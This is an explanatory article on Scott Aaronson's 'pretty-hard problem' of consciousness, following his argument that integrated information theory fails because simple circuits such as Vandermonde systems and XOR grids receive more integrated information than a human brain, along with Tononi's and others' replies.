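# Scott Aaronson's "pretty-hard problem": judging theories of consciousness by clear cases

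## The pretty-hard problem and the test Aaronson proposed

The pretty-hard problem of consciousness is the problem of saying which physical systems are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named it in a May 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. In the post, he explained why he rejected integrated information theory (IIT), a mathematical theory of consciousness created by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. He also proposed judging any answer to the problem by first checking whether it is right about systems on which common sense is already firm, such as an awake person or a rock.

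"Conscious" here means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A person and a computer with a camera can both sort objects by colour, but the person also experiences the colours, and nearly everyone supposes that the computer does not. Intelligence, self-knowledge and free will are separate matters, although people sometimes call them "consciousness" too.

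### The hard problem and the zombie argument

The pretty-hard problem is named after the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's label from the 1990s for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Science usually explains what a thing does, how it changes over time and how its parts fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* points out that one can have all of that for a conscious mind and still sensibly ask why it is conscious. A full account of someone eating a strawberry would trace the signals from the tongue, the memories they stir and the words the person then says, but it would not obviously explain why the strawberry tastes of something to that person. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers wrote that everyone had known about the difficulty all along and that his main contribution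 was "a catchy name".

Philosophers often use zombies to illustrate the difficulty. A zombie is an imagined being that matches a conscious human physically and in behaviour but has no experience. Chalmers acknowledges in *Zombies on the web* that most people doubt zombies could exist in the actual world. Many still think the idea contains no contradiction, which is all the argument requires.

Aaronson finds the argument completely convincing and applies it to scientific theories of consciousness in general. If a theorist claims that some measurable quantity explains why experience exists, one can still imagine a being that has an enormous amount of the quantity and feels nothing. Aaronson imagines zombies whose Φ (phi), IIT's measure of how much integrated information a system has, is a trillion times a human's. Perhaps no such being could exist in our world because a high value always comes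 with experience, but that would be a further fact about our world that nobody could have deduced from the quantity alone. The reasoning doesn't depend on how Φ is defined, so a better-designed quantity would face the same objection.

Many philosophers are not persuaded by the zombie argument. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, reports in his 2025 paper *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* that most of them find zombies inconceivable, on the grounds that the same physical laws acting on identical beings should produce identical results. Someone who accepts the argument will answer that this shows at most what happens under the actual laws of nature.

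The dispute need not be settled here, because Aaronson added a note to his post saying that readers could reject the zombie material without affecting his case against IIT. He also thinks it perfectly reasonable to dismiss the hard problem as a distraction, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does. But he objects when a scientist claims both that nothing about consciousness remains to be explained once the brain and behaviour are understood, and that a new theory explains what remains.

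### From "why" to "which"

The pretty-hard problem is to find a theory that identifies which things have experience, which might be possible even if no theory can explain why experience exists. Aaronson calls it one of the deepest problems in science. He says he knows of no philosophical reason why it should be unsolvable, though humans seem nowhere near a solution. He suggests that a solution would let people settle their arguments over abortion, animal rights and artificial intelligence by calculation.

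In 2014, Aaronson defined the problem as finding a theory that identifies which systems are conscious *and* agrees with common sense wherever common sense has an answer. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, the slides for a talk in Tuscany, Aaronson (2019) asked only for a criterion for which physical systems have consciousness, and preferably also what kind and how much. On the next slide, he introduced agreement with common sense as part of his answer to how anyone could check a proposed criterion. The later wording is cleaner because it allows for a true theory that conflicts with common sense, a possibility Chalmers emphasized when he distinguished several versions of the problem.

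Some readers of the original post complained that "consciousness" was too vague a word to build a science on. Aaronson offered to drop the word. He wanted a principled theory of whatever quality most humans appear to have, that goes away under anaesthesia, that develops gradually from infancy, that dolphins, cats and frogs appear to have in decreasing measure, and that electrons, bananas and DVD players appear to lack. He was defining the quality by examples, and he used the same examples in his test.

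Philosophers who disagree about the hard problem still share this one:

- Physicalists hold that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical. They must then say which physical processes amount to it, since the brain processes that control blood sugar, for instance, seem to involve no experience.
- Dualists hold that experience is distinct from anything physical, but they usually think that laws of nature tie the two together. They need to know which physical states those laws connect with experience.
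- Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter already have some form of experience. They may look exempt, but most of them deny that every collection of such constituents has an experience of its own. A table consists of the same sort of constituents as a person, and on their view only the person is conscious as a whole. So they need a rule for which combinations count.

The problem as stated doesn't arise for people who deny that subjective experience exists. But they usually still want to know which animals or machines can be in pain, whatever pain turns out to be, and that question is hardly easier.

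### The test

The test has two stages. A theory must first agree with common sense about every system we can judge by common sense. It is worth applying to the remaining systems only if it passes the first stage.

In Aaronson's first post, the clear cases are that most humans are conscious, and that dogs and horses are conscious too, but less so. Rocks, livers, bacteria colonies and the digital computers that existed in 2014 are not conscious, or hardly. A room full of people has no "mega-consciousness" beyond the consciousness of each person in it. The hard cases are octopuses, fetuses, brain-damaged patients and hypothetical AI systems. A theory must also rank the clear cases correctly, so one that put a horse above a human would fail, as would one that left out horses altogether. A theory could give a thermostat a trace of consciousness without failing, because the clear cases at the bottom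 of the scale need only be hardly conscious.

Later the same month, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson gave a second version of the list, which he called "paradigm-cases". It says that a person is conscious except under anaesthesia, and that many animals appear to be conscious, though how much in any given species is far from obvious. It adds fish and coma patients to the hard cases. To the systems that are plainly not conscious, it adds Microsoft Word, a wall and a Reed-Solomon code, which is a method for correcting errors in stored data, used on CDs and DVDs. Nobody in the exchange disputed the people and the rocks, but by then Aaronson and Tononi were arguing about circuits as simple and regular as the wall and the code, so the second list treats as clear some cases that Tononi disputed.

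Aaronson relies on common sense to judge theories of consciousness because, he says, there is no independent "consciousness-meter". A chemist can test a new theory of acids by dipping a strip of paper in the solution, but nobody has a comparable test for experience, at least not in a system whose consciousness is in doubt. Aaronson argues that if a theory gets the clear cases wrong, it is hard to see what else it could get right.

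He also thinks the procedure is ordinary scientific practice. We would reject a thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice. Similarly, physicists checked that quantum mechanics reproduced classical results for large objects, and that relativity did so at low speeds, before relying on either theory in stranger conditions.

Aaronson's most developed comparison comes from mathematics. People called functions "continuous" long before anyone had an exact definition. They had in mind examples like x², which is continuous, and the floor function, which rounds every number down to a whole number and is not continuous because it jumps at each integer. Mathematicians chose the modern definition partly because it sorts such examples correctly. They could then apply it to a function like x·sin(1/x), which oscillates faster and faster as x approaches zero, and learn that it is continuous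 there if its value at zero is set to zero, which few people would have guessed. If a proposed definition had made x² discontinuous, that would have been a flaw in the definition rather than a surprising discovery about x². Aaronson sees fetuses, fish and future AIs as the equivalent of x·sin(1/x), the unclear cases that a theory of consciousness could help settle if it sorted the clear ones correctly.

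### Why the theory must also be short

Agreement with the clear cases cannot be the whole test. A commenter who signed as David pointed out that an enormous table could list every clear case with its correct answer and every other case with a random one. Infinitely many such tables match common sense but contradict one another about unclear cases such as the octopus. Another commenter, Sam Hopkins, asked why the Turing test would not suffice. In that test, a judge questions a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine.

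Aaronson replied to both that a theory of consciousness, like any other theory, has to be reasonably simple and natural. Specifically, he wanted a fairly short algorithm that takes a description of a system's physical state and returns how conscious the system is. The giant table is too long to qualify, and the Turing test fails because he also barred the algorithm from consulting a human judge. Hopkins then asked about an artificial intelligence that could play the judge. Aaronson agreed that such a program might well reproduce human opinions about what is conscious, but said it would presumably be far too long to count as a theory. By 2019 he had reduced the standard to a combination of logic, simplicity and agreement with how people use the word "consciousness" in relatively clear-cut cases.

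Brevity matters because a short rule can't list the clear cases one at a time. If it gets them all right, there is some reason to think it reflects what they have in common. The table's entry for the octopus, by contrast, is worthless because the other entries don't constrain it.

If a measure passed Aaronson's test, there would be some reason to think it tracked consciousness, but no proof. He imagined an improved measure that was tiny for livers and existing computers, large for human brains, and somewhat smaller for chimpanzee and dolphin brains. Years of effort would also have turned up no high-scoring system that did not look and act like a brain. Even then, he would say only that he could not rule out that the measure tracked consciousness, and that he would like to know its value for a fetus or an AI.

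Failing the test counts far more. In his second post, Aaronson wrote that a definition that misses the paradigm-cases is "certainly talking about something else". He was milder in the comments on the first post, where he said that the burden shifts to the theory's defenders to explain why its wrong answers are acceptable, and conceded that later discoveries can rescue a theory that looked refuted. The milder version is easier to defend, and it is enough to put a theory in serious difficulty.

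### Earlier versions of the problem

Lenhart Schubert used the phrase "pretty hard problem" before Aaronson, in *Partial Zombies, Prostheses, and a Pretty Hard Problem*, an abstract for a 2007 conference in Budapest. Aaronson wrote in 2014 that he knew of no standard name for the problem, and Schubert says that Aaronson arrived at the label independently. Both chose it because predicting experience may be easier than explaining it. Schubert's problem is to predict whether any intelligent being with senses is conscious, and what its experiences are like, whatever its physical make-up. It is narrower than Aaronson's in one respect, because it excludes things without senses, such as rocks and livers.

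The philosopher Ned Block had described a related difficulty even earlier, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002). He considers Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and supposes that Data's mental states work like ours at the level of everyday psychology, but that the machinery underneath has nothing relevant in common with a brain. Data's behaviour gives us a reason to think he is conscious. Learning that he is not human undercuts that reason, but the difference in machinery does not give us adequate grounds for thinking he is unconscious. Block concludes that we have no idea what evidence would settle the matter.

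When a commenter brought up Block's paper, Aaronson read it and said he didn't see much similarity, partly because his own problem is supposed to be easier than the hard problem and Block's harder. The two have more in common than that suggests. Block also has no doubt that humans are conscious and that rocks and laptops are not. He worries that, because a science of consciousness has to start from humans and creatures with similar brains, it is unclear what would justify extending its results to something built quite differently. This doubt concerns the second stage of Aaronson's test, and it could remain even if a theory passed the first stage perfectly.

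### Integrated information theory in outline

Tononi first proposed IIT in 2004. He begins with experience, whereas most neuroscientists who study consciousness begin with the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory rests on five properties of experience that he takes to be self-evident. Experience exists for the one who has it, and it has structure. Each experience is specific and different from others the subject might have had. It is unified, so someone looking at a cue ball sees one white, round thing and not whiteness plus roundness. It also has definite borders.

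Tononi turns each property into a requirement on the physical system. The unity of experience, for example, becomes the requirement that the system's parts depend on one another, so that dividing it in two always loses something. Φ measures how much is lost in the least damaging division. The light sensors in a digital camera do not affect one another, so cutting the array in half loses nothing and the array as a whole has a Φ of zero. Neurons in the cortex affect one another constantly. IIT holds that consciousness is integrated information of this kind, not just that Φ accompanies it, and that more Φ means more consciousness.

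The strength of this reasoning is open to question. Tononi describes the move from the properties of experience to the physical requirements as an inference to the best explanation, which is weaker than a proof. Aaronson complains that nobody has given anything resembling a derivation of Φ itself, and that its definition has often changed.

IIT does give the expected answer in many of the clear cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a rock has no Φ, that deep sleep should have less than waking life, and that the sparse connections in an ordinary computer chip severely limit its Φ. IIT also implies that a room full of people is not conscious as a whole, because the people exchange far less information than circulates inside each head, and the theory counts only the system where integration peaks. Aaronson called IIT a serious and honourable attempt and praised its brevity,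 but he rejected it because it also makes certain very simple circuits more conscious than any human.

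## The counterexample: a simple calculation with more integrated information than a brain

To show that a simple circuit could have a higher Φ than a brain, Aaronson needed a definition of Φ he could calculate with. He had trouble finding a complete one because the literature contained several competing versions, so he wrote a simplified definition based on Tononi's.

### How to calculate Φ

Take a system of n variables, each with a finite number of possible values. At every tick, an update function takes the n current values and returns n new ones. A bipartition divides the variables into two groups, A and B.

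To find how much A affects B, hold B's current values fixed, choose A's values at random, and see how much B's next values vary. Shannon entropy measures the variation in bits. It is zero if B's next values always come out the same, and k bits if there are 2^k equally likely outcomes. The result is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). Swapping the groups gives EI(B→A), and the two are then added:

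Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Φ depends on the weakest division of the system, but choosing the bipartition with the smallest sum would usually select a very uneven one. If B is a single on-off variable, for example, the sum cannot exceed 2 bits, however integrated the system is. Tononi therefore divided each sum by the number of variables in the smaller group and chose the bipartition with the lowest ratio. Φ is the original sum for that bipartition, not the ratio.

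### The Vandermonde system

In a Vandermonde matrix, row i lists the powers of i: 1, i, i², i³ and so on. Aaronson's system multiplies the current values of its n variables by such a matrix to get their next values. It does the arithmetic modulo a prime p, so numbers wrap round to zero at p, as the hours on a clock do at twelve. Each variable can therefore hold log₂ p bits.

A's influence on B depends only on the block of the matrix in B's rows and A's columns. The effective information is log₂ p times the block's rank. The rank is the number of independent quantities that B's new values carry about A, and it can't exceed the size of the smaller group. If p is large enough, every block of a Vandermonde matrix reaches that limit, so every bipartition has a ratio of 2 log₂ p, the highest possible. A matrix can preserve all information and still have a Φ of zero. The identity matrix does this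 by copying each variable unchanged, like the light sensors in a camera.

Φ is undefined here because every bipartition ties for the lowest ratio, and the definition doesn't specify which bipartition's sum to report. With n = 4 and p = 11, separating one variable from the other three gives a sum of 2 log₂ 11, about 6.9 bits. Dividing the variables two and two gives 4 log₂ 11, about 13.8 bits. The ratio is about 6.9 in both cases.

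Aaronson broke the tie by keeping only the first half of the rows and using each one twice. In the four-variable case, the rows are (1,1,1,1) twice and (1,2,4,8) twice. If the current values are a, b, c and d, then variables 1 and 2 both become a + b + c + d, and variables 3 and 4 both become a + 2b + 4c + 8d, all modulo 11. The bipartitions now differ:

| Bipartition | Effective information each way | Sum | Ratio |
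|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} against {3,4} | log₂ 11 | 2 log₂ 11 ≈ 6.9 bits | log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 |
| {1,3} against {2,4}, or {1,4} against {2,3} | 2 log₂ 11 | 4 log₂ 11 ≈ 13.8 bits | 2 log₂ 11 ≈ 6.9 |
| Any one variable against the other three | log₂ 11 | 2 log₂ 11 ≈ 6.9 bits | 2 log₂ 11 ≈ 6.9 |

The split {1,2} against {3,4} has the lowest ratio because it keeps the duplicates together. Randomising variables 1 and 2 changes the next values of 3 and 4, but those values are always equal, so together they carry only one number's worth of information. Φ is therefore about 6.9 bits, half of the 13.8 bits that the four variables can hold. The same reasoning gives Φ = (n/2) log₂ p for any n divisible by four.

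Aaronson called the repetition an "ironic little hack", because it ensures a large Φ by making the system less integrated. The philosopher Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, suggests breaking ties differently, by reporting the smallest of the tied sums. Under this rule, the original matrix has a Φ of only 2 log₂ p, whatever its size, and repeating the rows multiplies that by n/4. A measure of integration should not increase when a system becomes less integrated, and Aaronson took this behavior as a sign that the definition was fragile.

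He then imagined a system with n of about 10^14, which he thought existing computers could manage. Since p has to be larger than n, Φ would be more than 2 × 10^15 bits. If we model a brain as roughly 10^11 neurons that either fire or don't, its Φ can't exceed about 10^11 bits. A more detailed model would raise the brain's limit, but we could also increase n.

This system only evaluates a polynomial. The current values are the coefficients, and each row gives the polynomial's value at one point. The Reed-Solomon codes in CD and DVD players use the same calculation because it makes every stored value depend on all the original ones, which lets a player reconstruct data that a scratch has destroyed. Aaronson saw no hint of consciousness in this calculation and concluded that integrated information, like computation and electricity, can exist without consciousness.

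### Circuits with few wires

Tononi objected that a matrix has no Φ because it is not a physical object. Aaronson explained in *Integrated Information Theory* that, on Tononi's view, only an actual circuit for doing the multiplication has a Φ, and its value depends on how the gates and wires are arranged. The arrangement matters because a real logic gate connects to only a few others, and an ordinary chip that did the multiplication step by step might have a low Φ.

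Aaronson had anticipated the objection. In low-density parity-check codes, another family of error-correcting codes, each check involves only a few bits, yet every large set of outputs depends heavily on every large set of inputs. He did not prove that such a circuit has a large Φ, but he was confident that someone could construct one that does.

Such circuits have a large Φ because their wiring forms an expander graph. For example, a circuit might have n gates on the left and n on the right, with three wires leaving each gate. The network is an expander if, for some fixed positive number ε, every set of k gates on the left connects to at least (1 + ε)k gates on the right, or to all n if (1 + ε)k is more than n. Wiring the gates at random usually produces an expander. The gates can all be XOR gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1. Any division into two large groups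 then cuts many wires, and Φ grows in proportion to n.

A commenter pointed out that expanders are hard to build because their long wires take up so much space. Aaronson replied that brains have the same problem. Much of the brain's interior is white matter, which is essentially cabling between regions of grey matter, so if space limits Φ in a circuit, it also limits Φ in a brain.

Networks can mix their inputs this thoroughly even when their size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant found such networks, which refuted his own conjecture from the 1970s that any function that mixed its inputs this well would need a large circuit.

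The argument also works with a simpler network than an expander. Tononi accepted that an expander would be conscious, and he said the same of XOR gates on a flat square grid, each joined only to its nearest neighbours. Aaronson put Φ at about √n for a grid of n gates, and at a small constant for a single line of gates. The difference comes from how many links must be cut to divide the network at its weakest point. Cutting a grid of a million gates down the middle severs a thousand links, one per row, while cutting a line of a million gates severs only one.

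The grid is therefore a much less efficient way to reach a high Φ. It would need around 10^22 gates to match the 10^11 bits allowed for the brain above. But the theory sets no limit on size. In his 2019 slides, Aaronson called the grid an even simpler counterexample than the matrix, and asked whether the grid was supposed to be to humans as humans are to bacteria.

### Newer versions of Φ

Tononi complained that Aaronson had used an outdated definition of Φ, though he didn't base his defence on this. Version 3.0 of the theory, published in 2014, had already dropped the division by group size that made the repeated rows necessary. Aaronson thought the details hardly mattered, since one could adjust the example to suit each new definition.

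Work on the current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, supports Aaronson. In this version, a set of units forms a conscious whole only if it scores higher on a quantity called φₛ than every other set that overlaps it. Φ is now the sum of the integrated information of the whole's parts and of the relations among them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, showed that Φ for N units can grow no faster than N² · 2^(2^N), and that uniform, grid-like systems are more likely to approach this limit.

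Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, then proved that a very simple system reaches enormous values. His system is a ring of on-off units. Each unit reads itself and the next two units clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of the three are on. For every ring of eight or more units whose number is not a multiple of three, he proved that the whole ring beats all its parts on φₛ, so that IIT counts it as a single conscious entity. When all the units are on, Φ is at least

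2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This comes to more than 26 million for 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. Mayeux checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step.

On Aaronson's definition, the same ring has a Φ of at most 4 bits at any length, because cutting it into two arcs severs only a few links. IIT 4.0 therefore gives rapidly growing values to a kind of circuit that scored close to zero on the older definition. This doesn't show that a ring of 40 units outscores a brain, because the two versions use different scales and nobody has calculated a brain's Φ under IIT 4.0, where the theoretical limit for billions of neurons is vastly higher than 10^46. Mayeux's proof shows that the Φ of a large enough ring would exceed any given value, but not how large the ring would have to be to exceed a brain's Φ.

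### Feedback

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, explain that under IIT, feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, are not conscious. The Vandermonde calculation seems to be one, since it takes a list of numbers, returns another and stops. Aaronson addressed this by repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input. Φ stays the same at every step because the effective information in this kind of system doesn't depend on the current values.

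Pruss found that Aaronson's formula doesn't require feedback. He describes two N × N layers, in which each output is 1 if the input beneath it or any of that input's neighbours is 1. All the inputs are 0 and the outputs never feed back into them, yet Φ is at least proportional to N. Pruss presents this as an even less intuitive example of what IIT would count as conscious. It is better evidence against the simplified formula than against IIT, since the full theory rules out consciousness in a system without feedback. The square grid and Mayeux's ring are stronger counterexamples to IIT because their units influence one another in loops.

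### Limiting what Φ is supposed to show

In the comments on Aaronson's first post, the mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether there were any counterexamples in nature, such as an organ or a colony of bees. Kalai argued that the criticism would be much weaker if Tononi claimed only that Φ tracks consciousness in natural systems. Aaronson admitted he had no decisive natural example. A reader of his second post suggested a diamond, in which every atom is bonded to four others, but then noted that vibrations would die out before crossing a large diamond.

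But Tononi never limited his claim to natural systems. He applies the theory to computers too, and a version restricted to natural systems would not apply to artificial intelligence. Another commenter proposed counting only integration that emerges without a designer's guidance. Aaronson answered that he could start with local connections and let them change at random until they formed an expander.

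A larger concession came from Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch and had spent six and a half years on IIT. In letters that Aaronson published in June 2014, Griffith agreed that Φ as it stood could at most be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. He suggested that Tononi might have to "wash his hands of sufficiency claims" to win over hard scientists.

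Griffith defended the idea that consciousness might turn up in unexpected places. He pointed out that people in Lord Kelvin's day had to accept that even the coldest thing they had ever touched contained heat. Aaronson replied that he objected only to the ranking, which he compared to a theory of heat that says an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder.

If a high Φ is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, a grid can have one without being conscious, and the counterexample fails. But anyone who takes this view gives up the theory's central claim, that consciousness *is* integrated information. The theory also no longer solves the pretty-hard problem, because it can be used to rule systems out but not to identify which of the rest are conscious. Aaronson doubted that a high Φ is even necessary. Two large components with only a weak link between them would have a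 low Φ, yet they could perfectly simulate a system with a high Φ. One would then have to call the original conscious and the simulation not, although they behave identically.

### Is Φ defined for a brain at all?

The comparison between a circuit and a brain assumes that both have a Φ. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that version 3.0 doesn't provide one for physical systems in general. They identify three problems:

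- The formula needs a measure of the distance between any two states of a system. For on-off units one can count the units that differ, but for other systems there are several reasonable measures and no principled way to choose.
- The formula treats all possible states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.
- The next state must depend only on the present one. Brain activity also depends on its earlier history at many levels of description. Φ is supposed to be the maximum over all levels, so a single level with memory is enough to leave it undefined.

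Idealised logic gates avoid all three problems, so Aaronson's calculation is still mathematically valid. But IIT assigns no value to a human brain, so it is no longer clear that the theory makes his circuit more conscious than a person. This is hardly a defence of IIT, because it means the theory does not get the clearest case right.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, report that continuous quantities and memory still cause problems in IIT 4.0, and that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. They nevertheless defend the theory against the grid counterexample. They grant that the Φ of a grid of inactive gates grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but argue that its experience would be minimal. Left alone, the grid never changes state, so on their reading of IIT it would have one experience when first assembled and no more while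 it stayed inactive. That experience would be of empty space, with no sense of time.

They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including average Φ, how much the contents of experience vary over time, and how complex those contents are. An inactive grid would score highly only on average Φ. They acknowledge that it may still seem counterintuitive for a grid to have any experience, but consider this a much smaller problem than unlimited consciousness.

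In defending IIT, Barrett and colleagues concede Aaronson's point about Φ. IIT 4.0 states that Φ is the quantity of consciousness, but they can accept the grid's enormous Φ only because they deny that more Φ means more consciousness in the ordinary sense. They say the grid challenges the usefulness of Φ, though not the whole of IIT.

Part of their argument also depends on the grid being inactive. That part would apply to Mayeux's ring with every unit on, since that state never changes either, but not to a grid whose gates keep switching or a Vandermonde system that keeps feeding its output back in. For those, they would have to rely on the simplicity of the experience alone. They offer no rule for weighing simplicity against a very high Φ, so we can't yet tell from their proposal whether a large, active grid would be more or less conscious than a frog.

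## Whether common sense can refute a theory of consciousness

Tononi answered Aaronson the following week with a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, which Aaronson shared on his blog along with a reply. Tononi agreed that IIT implies a large grid of XOR gates would be conscious, and he accepted that conclusion. He and Aaronson disagreed about whether it was a reason to reject the theory. Tononi wanted to test theories against established facts about consciousness and the brain, and he did not count the claim that the grid lacks experience as one of them.

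### Is a conscious grid a discovery or a misuse of the word?

Tononi saw no more reason to trust our intuition that a grid isn't conscious than the intuition, which people held for millennia, that the Sun goes round the Earth.

Aaronson replied that corrections of this sort come late in a science, once people agree about what they are studying. Researchers are still settling what "consciousness" means, and they have little besides the clear cases to guide them. Physicists now define temperature in terms of molecular motion, which is hardly intuitive, but by that definition boiling water is still hotter than ice. If it weren't, they would have needed another name for the quantity. Similarly, Aaronson thinks that if Φ ranks a grid above a person, it may measure something, but it doesn't measure consciousness.

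A commenter called Jochen objected that scientists sometimes revise their clear cases. Biologists once grouped animals by their visible features, and nobody would have put a chicken with a tyrannosaur. They changed their minds because they found better evidence of ancestry.

Chalmers, who commented on both posts, doubted that "consciousness" gets its meaning from a list of examples. "Chair" may work that way, but two people who disagree about whether Jesus was divine don't necessarily mean different things by "divine". In Chalmers's view, each of us learns what consciousness is from our own experience and then asks what else has it. A solipsist, who thinks nobody else is conscious, may be irrational but is using the word in the ordinary sense, and so is Tononi when he says that a grid is conscious.

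Aaronson responded by distinguishing consciousness itself, which each of us can observe only in our own case, from "apparent consciousness", the intelligent behaviour that should lead a reasonable person to infer consciousness. He said the pretty-hard problem was about apparent consciousness. As Chalmers noticed, this weakens his case, because Tononi's theory is about consciousness itself, and Tononi never claimed that a grid behaves intelligently.

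Aaronson gave a better answer later in the thread. Suppose someone says that boiling water is really cold and only seems hot because we touch it. A listener might not be able to refute this on the spot, but could fairly say that the speaker had taken on "a staggering burden of evidence". Aaronson thinks that anyone who attributes experience to a grid takes on the same burden. This answer treats common sense as evidence about consciousness, no longer as part of the word's definition. Evidence can be outweighed, so whether the objection succeeds depends a lot on how good Tononi's other arguments are.

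### From the properties of experience to Φ

Tononi's main positive argument is that IIT derives its measure from experience itself. In his essay, he turns five properties of experience into postulates about physical systems. One postulate is that a conscious system must have causal power over itself.

Aaronson said he didn't fully understand the postulates, because the papers explain terms such as "mechanism" and "causal power" using other terms he found equally unclear. He was also far less sure of them than of his own postulate, that he and his reader are conscious and his toaster is not. And he couldn't see how they lead to Φ, or why, for instance, the measure should consider only divisions into two parts. In the letters Aaronson published, Virgil Griffith agreed and called the missing derivation "a pothole in the theory".

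Chalmers thought the deeper difficulty was that the five properties may not be enough to make a system conscious, even if every conscious system has them. He suggested that IIT leaves out a sixth property, that experiences are always available to a subject who can use them. The brain's visual system uses its information, but a bare grid doesn't. Chalmers admitted that nobody has worked out what kind of use counts, but a requirement like this could exclude the grid without excluding people.

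### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. Yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, while removing the cortex destroys it. Tononi thought a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts like this one, and by the loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep and certain seizures. IIT's explanation of the cerebellum case is that the cerebellum's basic modules lack sideways connections to one another, so it is badly suited to integrating information.

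Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It might have a rich consciousness, which surgeons destroy without "us" finding out. Dreamless sleep might be full of experiences that nobody remembers. If common sense entitles us to dismiss these possibilities, he argued, it also entitles us to dismiss the conscious grid. Aaronson said he would be a million times more inclined to believe in a conscious cerebellum than in a conscious grid, because he could imagine neuroscientists discovering hidden intelligence in the cerebellum.

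Koch replied that IIT does not imply that a cerebellum on its own would be unconscious, since its Φ is probably above zero. The theory, he said, explains the narrower fact that patients who lose their cerebellum don't complain of losing any experience, though they may walk unsteadily and speak less clearly. Another commenter, Matt, likewise argued that the evidence concerns the consciousness that can report on itself, and that IIT is supposed to identify which parts of the brain belong to it.

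Aaronson called the distinction immaterial. In his view, the cerebellum's low Φ supports IIT only if we can infer that the cerebellum has no consciousness at all from the fact that it isn't the seat of ours. But Koch and Matt are right that the distinction matters. A patient's reports can show that the cerebellum contributes little to the patient's own experience, whether or not it has a separate consciousness that it can't report. Tononi can therefore use this evidence without relying on the kind of intuition he rejects.

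The evidence from the cerebellum is still weaker than he suggests. The commenter Ben Standeven pointed out that a low Φ for the cerebellum does not by itself show that it lies outside the conscious whole. That would also require comparing the Φ of the cortex with that of the whole brain, and nobody can calculate either. The evidence also comes from people who can say what they feel, so it can help locate consciousness within a person but can't show whether a grid is conscious.

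### The blank wall and the rope

Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem less strange. When we look at a blank screen, the experience seems empty, but we are aware of countless locations, some to the left of others or above them, some close together and some far apart. We perceive these relations without calculating anything. According to IIT, some physical mechanism must account for them, and a grid of connected elements could do so even while the elements are off.

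Aaronson first read this as an argument that a wall must be conscious because seeing one is a rich experience. He answered that being able to smell a rose doesn't mean the rose can smell you. In June 2014 he apologised for suggesting that Tononi believed anything so silly, though he still couldn't work out what Tononi meant. Chalmers offered a reconstruction that starts from certain structural properties shared by grids and conscious systems, but it relies on the doubtful premise that having these properties is enough for consciousness.

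Koch added that the mammalian cortex is a thin sheet, and that the areas that deal with sight, hearing and touch contain many grid-like networks. This makes it plausible that grids shape our experience of space, but it doesn't imply that a grid outside a brain would experience anything.

Aaronson preferred to object that looking at a rope is a structured experience too. Some points are to the left of others, some lie between others, and they have a natural order that the points on a wall lack. He asked why IIT then grants so much consciousness to gates spread across a wall and so little to gates strung along a rope. Koch pointed out that a line of gates has a small but nonzero Φ. Aaronson agreed, but under the versions of Φ they were discussing, making the line longer would never raise Φ much. He thought nothing in the experience of looking at walls and ropes explained the difference.

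Tononi's group later examined lines in detail in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (Haun and Tononi, 2019), which describes felt space as a collection of "spots" of every size that overlap, merge and contain one another. Haun and Tononi modelled a line of eight on-off units, each connected to itself and its immediate neighbours. With all eight units off, they found that 133 of the 255 possible groups of units had a cause and an effect within the line that would be partly lost if the group were cut up. They argue that the causes and effects of these groups are related in the same ways as the spots, and that the result extends to two-dimensional grids.

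The sideways connections are essential. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) compared a grid-like network with one that lacked them. Both could represent where a stimulus was and direct the eye towards it, but only the grid had a causal structure that matched felt space.

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) treat time similarly in *Why does time feel the way it does?* When we hear the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the first three notes still seem present, but receding, as the fourth arrives. Their model is a row of seven units, each of which influences its neighbour on one side much more strongly than its neighbour on the other. They argue that this asymmetry gives the row's causal structure a direction, and that this direction corresponds to the felt flow of time.

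These studies answer part of the rope objection. Under IIT, a line does have structure, and its natural order even plays a role in experience. But Comolatti and colleagues assume that their row belongs to a larger conscious system, and Haun and Tononi do not show that theirs would be conscious on its own. In IIT, whether a system is conscious on its own depends on how integrated it is, not on how closely its structure resembles felt space. If lines and grids both have the right sort of structure, that structure can't explain why a grid should be so much more conscious than a line.

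The contrast between ropes and walls may not hold in the current version of IIT. Mayeux's ring, a line of units joined at the ends, has an enormous Φ. IIT may therefore treat ropes and walls less arbitrarily than Aaronson thought, but only because it also gives vast values to something as simple as a loop of rope.

### Matching our intuitions and being correct

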